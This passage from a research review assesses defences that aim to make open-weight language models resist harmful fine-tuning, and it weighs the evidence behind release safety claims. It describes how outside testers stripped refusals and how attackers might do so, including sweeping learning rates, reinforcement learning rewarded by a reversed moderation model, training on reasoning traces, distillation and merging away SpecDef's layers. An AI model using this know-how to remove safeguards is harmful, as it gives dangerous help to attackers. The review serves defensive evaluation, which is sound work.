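Vaccine failed completely in this run, because the attacker ended up with a model that was both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is designed to make the model collapse, but Zephyr lost only seven points of accuracy. VAA, a relative of Vaccine that pays more attention to the safety examples a model handles worst, did better. With VAA, Qwen3-8B became more harmful but much less useful.

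VAA on Zephyr was the clearest success, with harmfulness staying low at all three learning rates. However, the protected model began with much lower general accuracy than the undefended one (42.5% versus 66.4%). Zloczower and colleagues also point out that the attack lasted only three epochs, so they cannot tell whether VAA would have withstood a longer one.

They describe most of the defences as delaying harmful fine-tuning, but the delay was often short. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, at about the same stage of training as in the undefended model. Each run used one random seed, so individual results are uncertain, but the overall pattern is more reliable because it appeared with every defence and on all four models.

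Two other papers from 2026 add evidence beyond longer training. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that simple, well-known methods can also get harmful answers from open-weight language models with these defences, without fine-tuning. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* found a weakness in CLAMP, which it also tested on language models, and reports that other immunisation methods for image generators and classifiers share this weakness.

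### Why developers and outsiders get different results

In a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, Casper and colleagues noted that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. In tests by other researchers, the best result is only several hundred steps. The table compares results for five defences. Its two columns often use different measures, so they show how the conclusions changed but not the exact size of the gap.

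| Defence | Developers' result | Result from another group |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples | Almost as harmful as an undefended model in the worst of five runs (Qi and colleagues) |
| TAR | Withstood up to 5,000 steps | Reached 60% on WMDP-Bio in 66 to 126 steps at four of five learning rates (Rosati and colleagues) |
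| Booster | Harmful score up to 17 points lower than Vaccine's | Within 0.04 of the undefended model's average on two models (Hossain and colleagues) |
| Vaccine | Harmful score of 48%, against 55% without it, when 10% of the data was harmful | Within 0.013 of undefended Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate (Zloczower and colleagues) |
| IMMA | 80% less nudity than the original model | 63% less (Rosati and colleagues) |

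Random variation explains part of the gap. Suppose an attack succeeds in one run out of five. A developer who runs it once will probably see it fail and report that the defence held. An attacker who runs it five times has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once, rising to 89% with ten runs. A defence's worst result is more informative than its average because an attacker needs only one successful run.

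The choice of attack settings can also change how strong a defence looks. TAR looks strong at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, but at $5\times10^{-6}$ it appears to delay the attack only modestly. Developers who test a few learning rates can easily miss those at which an attack succeeds, particularly if they used similar attacks to build the defence. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each attack. Such a wide search favours the attacker, but a real attacker with the weights could do the same.

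The overlap between defence and attack data that *Antibody* reports for RepNoise and Booster probably made some of the original results look better. Zloczower and colleagues kept the two kinds of data apart. But overlap cannot explain all of the failures in later tests. Qi, Wei and colleagues attacked RepNoise with its developers' own datasets and TAR with the biology data its developers had used to train the defence, and both defences failed even though these data should have favoured them.

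Attack size matters most for defences developed in research on fine-tuning services. In Vaccine's main test, at most 200 of the customer's 1,000 examples were harmful, whereas Zloczower and colleagues used 9,000 examples, all harmful.

Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of attack size with a much weaker LoRA attack, which had at most 64 steps and used data that was 2% harmful, and they tuned the defences' settings against it. Booster then lowered the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After the full-strength LoRA attack, all of these models scored at least 0.82.

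## What has not been tested on language models

Some attacks are missing from the tests of immunisation on language models, some have defeated the defences, and in several cases a defence held only against a small attack. The table below separates these cases. "Held" means that the defence resisted the attack its testers ran, which was usually small. The last column lists tests missing from all the studies named in the sections above, as of 5 December 2026, though other groups may have run some of them. One row mentions mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word.

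| | Image models | Language models | No test found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Up to about 0.9 billion parameters | Up to 20 billion, mostly 7 to 9 billion | Immunised models above 20 billion |
| Architecture | Convolutional networks, vision transformers, diffusion models | Standard transformers and one mixture-of-experts model | Attacks that train only some of the experts |
| Reasoning models | Not applicable | Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-20B, attacked with ordinary questions and answers | Attacks that train on written-out reasoning |
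| LoRA or full-parameter training | IMMA held in part against both | Most defences failed against LoRA; BECON held for about 35 steps of full fine-tuning | The condition-number method against full fine-tuning of a language model |
| Reinforcement learning | None | Only a related method, which weakened PATCHER | Reinforcement learning against any immunised model |
| Optimiser | SOPHON failed against Adam and Adadelta in long runs | SpecDef held against three unusual optimisers at its strongest settings; RMSProp weakened PATCHER | BECON against anything but AdamW |
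| Attack budget | Mostly small; SOPHON failed at a larger one | Most defences failed at larger ones | BECON against full fine-tuning for more than five epochs |
| Harmful data unlike the defender's | IMMA failed: a model immunised against Van Gogh's style still learned Monet's | BECON held against one new dataset; PATCHER helped little against another | BECON against a different kind of harm |
| Benign trainability | GIFT mostly kept it; IMMA reduced it | BECON mostly kept it on three simple tasks; SpecDef removes it | A long, demanding harmless task, such as learning a new language |
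| Independent replication | IMMA, confirmed in part | RepNoise, TAR, Booster and Vaccine, which mostly failed | BECON, PATCHER and SpecDef |

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and a scoring program rewards the good ones. An attacker could reverse a moderation model so that it rewards harmful answers, and would then need only harmful questions to train on, not harmful answers. None of the nine attacks that Hossain and colleagues ran works this way. The closest test attacked PATCHER with direct preference optimisation, which trains on fixed pairs of answers.

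It is hard to predict how an immunised model would fare against reinforcement learning. If the model complies only once in a thousand attempts, nearly every answer gets no reward and training has little to learn from, so strong refusals might slow reinforcement learning more than they slow supervised fine-tuning. But an attacker could first fine-tune on a few harmful examples to raise the compliance rate to one in twenty, then use reinforcement learning to raise it further. BECON and Booster also shape the loss on a fixed set of harmful answers, whereas reinforcement learning would train on whatever the model writes. A useful experiment would compare three attacks on the same immunised model, with equal compute: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and a short run of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

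Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some of the models in the table can do this, but the attacks on them used plain questions and answers. Nguyen and colleagues leave reasoning models to future work. An attacker could train on the intermediate steps, for example by teaching the model to produce reasoning that leads it to comply instead of refusing. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning combined with repeated reasoning can take a model well beyond its advertised capabilities, so a defended model that fails a quick multiple-choice test may still show the tested ability when it reasons for longer.

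Casper and colleagues also list ways of altering a model that researchers had not yet tried against tamper-resistant training. They include merging the model with another, pruning some of its weights, and distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's outputs. Distillation is a particular problem for immunisation because the attacker never has to fine-tune the protected weights.

### The size of the tested models

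The largest immunised model in these studies is GPT-OSS-20B, which Rosati and colleagues protected with SpecDef. Leading open-weight models are now far larger. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters.

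| Model | Test | Parameters | Kimi K3.1 Pro is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | BECON and the adapted condition-number method | 7 billion | 400 |
| Llama-3-8B | Many outside tests of defences | 8 billion | 350 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | SpecDef | 20 billion | 140 |
| Llama-3-70B | Attacked without a defence | 70 billion | 40 |

These factors overstate the difference in some respects, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, according to the Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). That is still 13 times as many as an eight-billion-parameter model has. The same report puts Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on a ranking based on real users' tasks.

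Size alone does not seem to protect a model. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned undefended models with LoRA on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached a harmfulness score of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. It is unknown whether defences get stronger or weaker with model size. Casper and colleagues cite one case in which data filtering, as implemented on gpt-oss, did not work, but they also warn that developers publish too little about their filtering to allow precise comparisons.

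A large developer should have enough computing time for such a test. BECON took 5.7 hours for Llama-2-7B. If the time grew in proportion to the total number of parameters, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 2,300 hours on one graphics card. Memory is the harder requirement. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up 5.6 terabytes, enough to fill 70 cards with 80 gigabytes each before any training starts. Few university groups have that much hardware, so developers of large models would probably have to run the tests themselves or lend outsiders the machines. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests.

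People often compress large models by quantisation, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. This raises another problem that does not come up in the small tests. At 4 bits, Kimi K3.1 Pro shrinks to about 1.4 terabytes. Rosati and colleagues tried quantisation as an attack on SpecDef and found that it immediately destroyed the model's numerical stability. They count this as a failed attack, but an honest user who compressed a protected model would presumably also break it. Quantisation might also remove part of a subtler defence such as BECON. Researchers could check both possibilities with little compute by quantising a protected seven-billion-parameter model, measuring its ordinary performance, and then repeating the fine-tuning attack.

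### Settings that work on one model and fail on another

A defence that transfers in principle may also need different settings for each model. Deforming five layers with a multiplier of 10,000 made every relearning run on Llama-3.1-8B diverge. The same settings barely helped on Stable Diffusion, where the attacked model's pictures contained 271 instances of nudity on average, compared with 311 without protection, and results varied widely between runs. Rosati and colleagues had to deform 25 layers to bring the count to zero. The attacks also differed, with full fine-tuning on Llama and LoRA on Stable Diffusion, so the type of model may not be the only reason for the different results.

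Adding a second defence can undo the first. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a Llama model protected with RepNoise gave harmful answers to about 10% of test questions after 2,597 steps. When Rosati and colleagues added SpecDef with a multiplier of 1,000, the rate reached 71% after about 40 steps, and the model remained coherent. They suggest that RepNoise works by flattening the loss and that SpecDef reverses this. With a multiplier of 100,000, every run diverged.

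A developer can't assume that settings from a published experiment will protect a different model, or the same model after other safety training. No scaling study has tested whether the right settings can be predicted from smaller models. In such a study, researchers would immunise several sizes of one model family, tune the defence on the smaller ones, predict the settings for the largest, and attack it without adjusting them further. If the prediction fails, every new model will need its own compute-intensive search for settings.

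### Are harmful and harmless text different enough?

In the linear theory, the ratio $r_{\max}/r_{\min}$ of the two datasets limits how far selective immunisation can go. None of the studies above reports this ratio for a language model.

This limit would be fairly easy to measure for the features that reach the final layer. In Llama-2-7B, each word or part of a word produces 4,096 numbers there, so a thousand answers of a hundred words each give at least 100,000 rows of data. The experimenter would build one matrix from harmful answers and one from harmless ones, then find the directions in which they differ most and least. If the limit were 5, a linear defence could make the harmful condition number at most five times the harmless one, while a limit of 10,000 would allow a much larger ratio.

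Such a measurement could easily mislead, because directions with almost no variation produce huge ratios by chance. The experiment needs a control that compares two random halves of one harmless dataset. Both halves come from the same source, so any large ratio between them is noise.

The choice of harmless data matters even more. BECON left Llama-2-7B able to learn three harmless tasks, which suggests that some separation is possible, but those tasks look very little like harmful questions. Casper and colleagues cite offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as closely intertwined abilities, and a security company would want to fine-tune on the kind of text that a defender wants to block. The experiment should therefore cover a range of harmless tasks, from film reviews to defensive security. If the ratio falls as the harmless tasks become more like harmful ones, current benchmarks make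 selective immunisation look easier than it is.

Selective immunisation might still be possible when the ratio is low. Self-destructing models blocked one task and kept another although both used the same biographies, a result the linear theory rules out. The second half of the experiment would have to immunise the model against harmful data and count the training steps each harmless task needs before and after. If the tasks with low ratios slow down most, the linear theory is a useful guide to language models. If they don't, the alignment condition may matter much less in practice than in theory.

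### Why did the direct adaptation fail?

The adapted condition-number method may have failed on Llama-2-7B because raising a condition number does not help language models, because the adaptation measured the wrong quantity, or because Nguyen and colleagues tuned it badly.

The paper's other results make the first explanation less likely. BECON's condition-number terms, used without its plateau term, lowered the harmful score in all 12 combinations of four models and three tasks, by 3.8 to 26.6 points. On Qwen2-7B, the model tested with three random seeds, the score on film reviews fell from 33.86% to 7.29%, and scores varied little between runs. These terms do help, although the condition number may not be the reason.

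Four checks would separate the explanations:

1. Measure the condition number that the adapted method is supposed to raise. If it barely moved, the implementation or its settings failed, and the experiment says little about the idea.
2. Attack the model by training only the final layer that turns features into words. If this attack slows down but LoRA does not, the method works on the part of the network it measures and the attacker simply trains another part.
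3. Apply the original regularisers to BECON's estimate of curvature. If they now protect the model, the measured quantity was at fault.
4. Tune both methods with the same number of trials, against an attack that neither has seen.

A similar check would show whether BECON's condition-number terms work only because one of them shrinks a harmful gradient. A comparison version could shrink all the group gradients by the same proportion. If this version protects the model equally well, the condition number is probably not why BECON works.

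### Does a larger condition number slow a whole language model?

Nguyen and colleagues tracked the condition number in a single LoRA module of a small model but did not test whether a higher condition number slows an attack.

Rosati and colleagues compared curvature with training time in very small networks, with layers six units wide. As they raised the largest singular value of a weight matrix, the loss became more sharply curved and training took more steps. However, they set the learning rate to a tenth of the reciprocal of the largest curvature, so sharper curvature automatically meant smaller steps, and an attacker could choose a different rate.

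Results from larger models also give reason for caution about relying on the shape of the loss near the released weights. Nguyen and colleagues scored how safe a model stays when its weights move a little in random directions. BECON did much better than Booster, scoring 31.81 to 18.75, but the two performed almost identically when an open-weight attacker fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. This shows that a defence can look much better near the released weights without lasting longer under attack, although the score does not measure curvature.

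A first measurement of the condition number on a full-sized model would take almost no extra computation. BECON already computes four group gradients at each training step but uses only their lengths, which give a lower bound on the estimated condition number. Using the angles between the gradients as well would give the estimate itself. Suppose two gradients both have a squared length of 4 and their inner product is 3.6. The lengths alone give a lower bound of 1, but the matrix of inner products has eigenvalues of 7.6 and 0.4, so the estimate is 19. Recording the estimate throughout immunisation would show whether it rises across the whole adapter, although four gradients cover only four of the many directions in which the parameters can move.

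A proper test would compare several versions of the same model that have different condition numbers but the same average harmful gradient size, since small gradients alone could explain the slowdown. The same attack would run on each version, at the learning rate that works best against that version, until the harmful score passes a fixed threshold. The full condition number is infinite for a LoRA loss, so a better measure would compare the steepest directions with typical flatter ones. If the number of steps needed to pass the threshold rises with this measure, the theory has support in a language model. The experiment should use both plain gradient descent and AdamW, because an effect that disappears with AdamW would be of little use against real attackers.

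### Can protection hold when the ability is already present?

Casper and colleagues think that training after pretraining may be fundamentally limited in its ability to remove some kinds of knowledge or make it inaccessible, and RepNoise and TAR probably left the harmful knowledge in the weights.

Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a version of Llama-3-8B that had not unlearned anything and that answered 51% of held-out biosecurity questions correctly. Training collapsed at a multiplier of 2,500, the same as in a model that had unlearned the material, so SpecDef's ability to block training doesn't depend on whether the model has biosecurity knowledge. But this protects very little, because anyone who downloads the model can use the knowledge it already contains without training it.

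An experiment with invented facts would give a clearer answer. A researcher could make up a thousand arbitrary facts about fictional chemicals and pretrain two small models, including the facts in the training data of only one. The researcher would then train both models to refuse questions about the chemicals and immunise the one pretrained on the facts. To attack the models, the researcher would fine-tune each on half of the facts and test it on the other half.

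The model that was not pretrained on the facts can only score at chance on the second half, because arbitrary facts cannot be worked out from one another. If the immunised model scores above chance, the attack has recovered knowledge left over from pretraining. If it stays at chance even after long attacks at many learning rates, the defence has prevented the attack from restoring an ability the model once had. The same setup could show how protection changes with the number of times each fact appeared in pretraining, which cannot be controlled in a model trained on the open internet.

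Even a model that passed this test might answer the questions if given the right documents. Casper and colleagues report that a model whose developers had filtered information about biological threats out of its training data could answer questions about them when its prompt included a textbook or scientific paper with the answer. They know of no tamper-resistant defence against this. A final version of the experiment should therefore let both models search a library that contains the invented facts, and measure how much protection remains.

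## What a safety claim can rest on

Missing evidence about immunisation matters more for an open-weight release than for a fine-tuning service. If a customer gets past a service's defences, the provider still has the training file, can take the fine-tuned model offline and can change the settings for the next customer. A developer that has published the weights can do none of this. It can stop offering the download, which slows the model's spread, or publish a safer replacement and hope that people switch. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists both measures, but neither removes the copies people already have.

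Attackers also choose their methods after the developer has built the defence, when they have the protected weights and often the paper describing it. They can keep trying for years, using methods that did not exist when the developer ran its tests.

### Immunisation as a reason for release

The claim that a release is safe because the model is immunised depends on at least five premises, and the evidence for them on language models is uneven.

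| Premise | Evidence for language models |
|---|---|
| 1. The model refuses dangerous requests as released | Good for plainly worded test questions; weaker for other prompts, since Kuo, Smith and Yadav got harmful answers from defended models without fine-tuning |
| 2. Harmful fine-tuning failed in the developer's tests | Good for small attacks; poor for larger ones, even in developers' own tests |
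| 3. Attackers who choose their own settings will do no better than the testers did | Outside tests contradict this for most older defences; no outside test found for BECON, PATCHER or SpecDef |
| 4. The training that still works costs more than attackers will pay | Little direct evidence; Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars |
| 5. Attackers have no cheaper way to get the same help | False for SpecDef, because an attacker can merge its extra layers away; doubtful for filtered models, which can answer from documents in the prompt |

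The conclusion depends on all five premises. If a developer is 80% sure of each one, and their doubts are independent, they should be only about 33% sure that all five are true.

Premise 5 also depends on which other models are available. If people can already download an equally capable model with no protection, an attacker will use that one. Immunising the new model then achieves little, but releasing it also adds little risk. Developers have relied on this low added risk more than on immunisation.

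If one of the premises fails, immunisation cannot be the reason for calling the release safe. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Saad Hossain, who led the TamperBench study, similarly says that current defences do not seem strong enough to guarantee that a public model stays safe once anyone can modify it. The release could still be safe for another reason. For example, a model that could not help with anything serious would be safe to publish with no defence at all.

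### From failed attacks to a low chance of success

Developers usually support premise 3 by reporting that their attacks failed. There is a standard statistical rule for how much such a record can establish. Suppose testers draw $n$ attacks at random from all those that people might run, and a fraction $p$ of that whole population would succeed. The chance that all $n$ fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

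$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 failures and no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, and after 300 it could be as high as about 1%.

Those figures are less reassuring because an attacker can try more than once. If the true success rate is at the upper bound, another $n$ random attacks have a 95% chance of including at least one success. To show with 95% confidence that someone who makes 40 random attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, a developer would need to see about 2,300 random attacks fail in a row.

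Real attackers don't choose at random, though. In the learning-rate sweep that Nguyen and colleagues ran on BECON, the harmful score averaged about 32% over six learning rates, but the highest was about 55%. If an attack counts as successful when the score passes 50%, two of the six rates succeeded. Someone who picks one of the six at random has a one-in-three chance, while someone who tries them all is certain to succeed. A developer who had tested only the two lowest rates would have seen scores of about 1% and reported that every attack failed. (With two failures, the exact upper bound on the success rate is 78%, so the rule would at least have given a warning.)

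A more extreme case shows why a low attack success rate may not help. If exactly one of a hundred possible settings breaks the defence every time, a developer who tests 30 of them at random has a 70% chance of missing it. The true success rate is only 1%, but an attacker who tries every setting will find the one that works. At 20 dollars a run, the full search costs 2,000 dollars.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent draws from the attacks people will run. Runs that differ only in their settings, like most of the 28 attacks in TAR's original evaluation, give less information than the same number of varied ones. If the testers never tried reinforcement learning, failed LoRA attacks can't put an upper limit on its success rate, however many they ran.

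Instead of sampling attack settings at random, developers can search for the ones that make a model most harmful. Hossain and colleagues used software to do this for each model they tested. If such a search fails to make a model harmful, that is stronger evidence about the worst case than the same number of failed random attempts, although the $3/n$ rule no longer applies and nothing equally simple replaces it. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers do not yet know which attack configurations a stress test needs and which are redundant. Until they do, even a large search might omit configurations that matter.

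A developer could still make a narrower claim that its tests do support. It could state the highest harmful score any run reached, and the range of learning rates, the optimisers, the datasets and the maximum number of steps it tested. Readers could then judge whether a likely attacker would stay within those limits. The developer could also apply the same defence to an older model whose unprotected weights are already public, and pay outsiders to break it. A successful attack would then do little harm. If the defence held, that would be better evidence than the developer's own tests, though not conclusive, since a defence that works on one model can fail on another.

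### What untested and partial defences are worth

Until the missing tests are run, it would be equally careless to assume that these defences will fail or that they will hold. BECON might withstand reinforcement learning, and outside groups might confirm PATCHER's results. Most of the earlier defences that outsiders retested did much worse than their developers had reported, which is a reason for pessimism, but a new method can differ from the old ones in ways that matter.

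How far a developer can rely on an untested defence depends on what happens if it fails. A developer that would have released the model anyway loses little by adding one, provided the model stays useful. The danger arises when a developer relies on the defence to release a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues do not offer BECON for that purpose. They write that it gives no universal guarantee, and that its protection may weaken when the harmful behaviour differs substantially from the examples used for immunisation.

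Making harmful fine-tuning harder can also put people off, even if it stops nobody who is determined. This is a reasonable argument for many kinds of protection, such as a bicycle lock, which is useful even though a thief with the right tools can cut it.

With open weights, however, one person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with everyone. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that the sharing site Hugging Face has about 7,000 models that people have explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. Anyone can find them by searching for words such as "uncensored". Suppose a thousand people want a version of a model that never refuses, and a defence raises the price of making one from 20 dollars to 2,000. Even if that deters 999 of them, the last one can pay and upload the result for the others to download.

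Deterrence should work better when attackers have a reason to keep their results secret. Someone training a model for a secret weapons project probably won't publish it, so the next such group has to repeat all the work. Deterrence may also work better for very large models, which few hobbyists can afford to fine-tune. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether developers can make models resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier, and whether the difficulty of obtaining harmful training data might also be a barrier.

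### Safety against accidents and security against attackers

The strongest case for using today's defences concerns people who mean no harm, which Rosati and colleagues treat as a matter of safety rather than security. In this setting, they see resistance to fine-tuning as a way to prevent accidental misuse, and one a developer might want in order to act responsibly and avoid liability.

Guo and colleagues' experiments showed that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can accidentally make it less safe. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service records might never check for this.

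A claim about accidents needs much less evidence than a claim about attackers, because honest users don't search for the most damaging setting or repeat a run until the refusals disappear. If testers draw a fair sample of the datasets and settings that ordinary users choose, the $3/n$ rule applies reasonably well. After 300 such runs without a loss of safety, a developer could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of ordinary runs would cause one. That might still be too many for a popular model, since 1% of 10,000 fine-tuning runs is 100 unsafe models.

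Few of the existing experiments support even this kind of claim. SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, so it is no use to the people it would protect. BECON's test on harmless maths data doesn't support the claim either, because the data hardly damaged the model with ordinary safety training. A better test would compare protected and unprotected models after fine-tuning on harmless datasets that are known to weaken refusals.

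The UK AI Security Institute takes a similar view of content filters that developers publish alongside open weights. Users can easily switch these filters off, but the institute considers them useful against accidents and unsophisticated users, and as components that other companies can build into products. Immunisation could be worth having for the same reasons, as long as nobody mistakes it for protection against experts.

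### Assuming that the safeguards will fail

In the two most informative release studies, developers removed their own models' safeguards and measured what the models could then do, so neither study relies on resistance to fine-tuning.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, estimated the worst-case risks of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before its release. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on a finished one.

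The first step was reinforcement learning that rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions, held up. This took only mild tuning of the settings. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) records that the model has no tamper-resistant safeguards against fine-tuning.

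The researchers then tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in two fields. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist datasets, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by another model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles. They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

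The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The cybersecurity training barely helped. Without hints, every model failed every task in simulated computer networks. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either field.

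This approach replaces the premises about resistance with two others: that attackers will not get much more out of the model than the testers did, and that what the testers got out of it is not too dangerous to publish. The first still extrapolates from attacks that were tried to attacks that might be, but it is far easier to believe than a premise about resistance. Ten examples may be enough to defeat a refusal, whereas proving this study wrong would require making an OpenAI model more capable than OpenAI's own researchers could with the company's best training methods.

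Wallace and colleagues say that they may have underestimated the worst case, because their datasets were small, their tools for the model were basic, and they did not further pretrain the model on the biology documents that had been filtered out. Better methods will also appear after release, and people can apply them to the old weights.

Wallace and colleagues also argued from a comparison with existing open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. That makes one more release look fairly harmless, but the same reasoning can justify a long series of releases. If each new model is 5% more capable than the best one available, and developers accept 5% as negligible every time, capability doubles after 15 releases. They warn about this and recommend looking at absolute risk too.

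The company Thinking Machines has since reported similar tests for Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models it released in 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* states that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" for an open-weight release. The company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. These versions gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models could provide. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release.

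Thinking Machines' decision therefore rests largely on comparison with other open models, and the company accepts that the balance will change as its models approach the frontier. For more capable models, it proposes opening access in stages, starting with monitored use, then hosted fine-tuning, and eventually the weights if the evidence supports it. It has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

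Measuring a model's capability without its safeguards can justify releasing it only if the stripped model is weak enough to publish; if it would be dangerous, the same test is a reason not to release it. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI expect that continued progress could bring even small open models to the High level, and that developers will then need new approaches such as immunisation, which aims to stop people tuning a model towards certain tasks. Their examples include self-destructing models, TAR and Booster. Outside tests have since found that TAR and Booster give little protection.

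### What official guidance asks for

The UK AI Security Institute gives similar advice in its 2025 guidance. It warns that no current technique offers hard guarantees, and that people can undo tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes with a few dozen examples. It ranks filtering the training data and audits with full access to the model among the most important measures, and considers worst-case testing after adversarial fine-tuning crucial for open-weight releases. The institute's confidence in filtering came from its own joint research, in which filtering was more than ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. The 2026 comparison of filtered and unfiltered models makes that advantage less certain.

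*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats the safeguards of open-weight models as relatively easy to remove. Its priorities include testing for worst-case misuse after deliberate retraining and developing effective ways to make models unlearn dangerous abilities. The second priority implies that developers cannot yet rely on unlearning.

The European Union comes closest to requiring tamper resistance. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) commit to safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The Code gives fine-tuning attacks as one example of such pressure. The measures must also suit how the company releases the model. The Code sets no minimum number of training steps or attack budget that the measures must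 withstand. Its examples of suitable measures include filtering training data, teaching a model to refuse, and holding back the weights at first, but not immunisation.

The Code is voluntary. Companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. The European Commission was due to start enforcing the Act for these models on 2 August 2026.

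Two further commitments would make it hard for a signatory to base its case on immunisation alone. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for people circumventing or disabling its safeguards. It must also report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for releasing the model would no longer hold. For a model protected by BECON, those conditions would include an attacker raising the learning rate fivefold, based on results from BECON's own developers.
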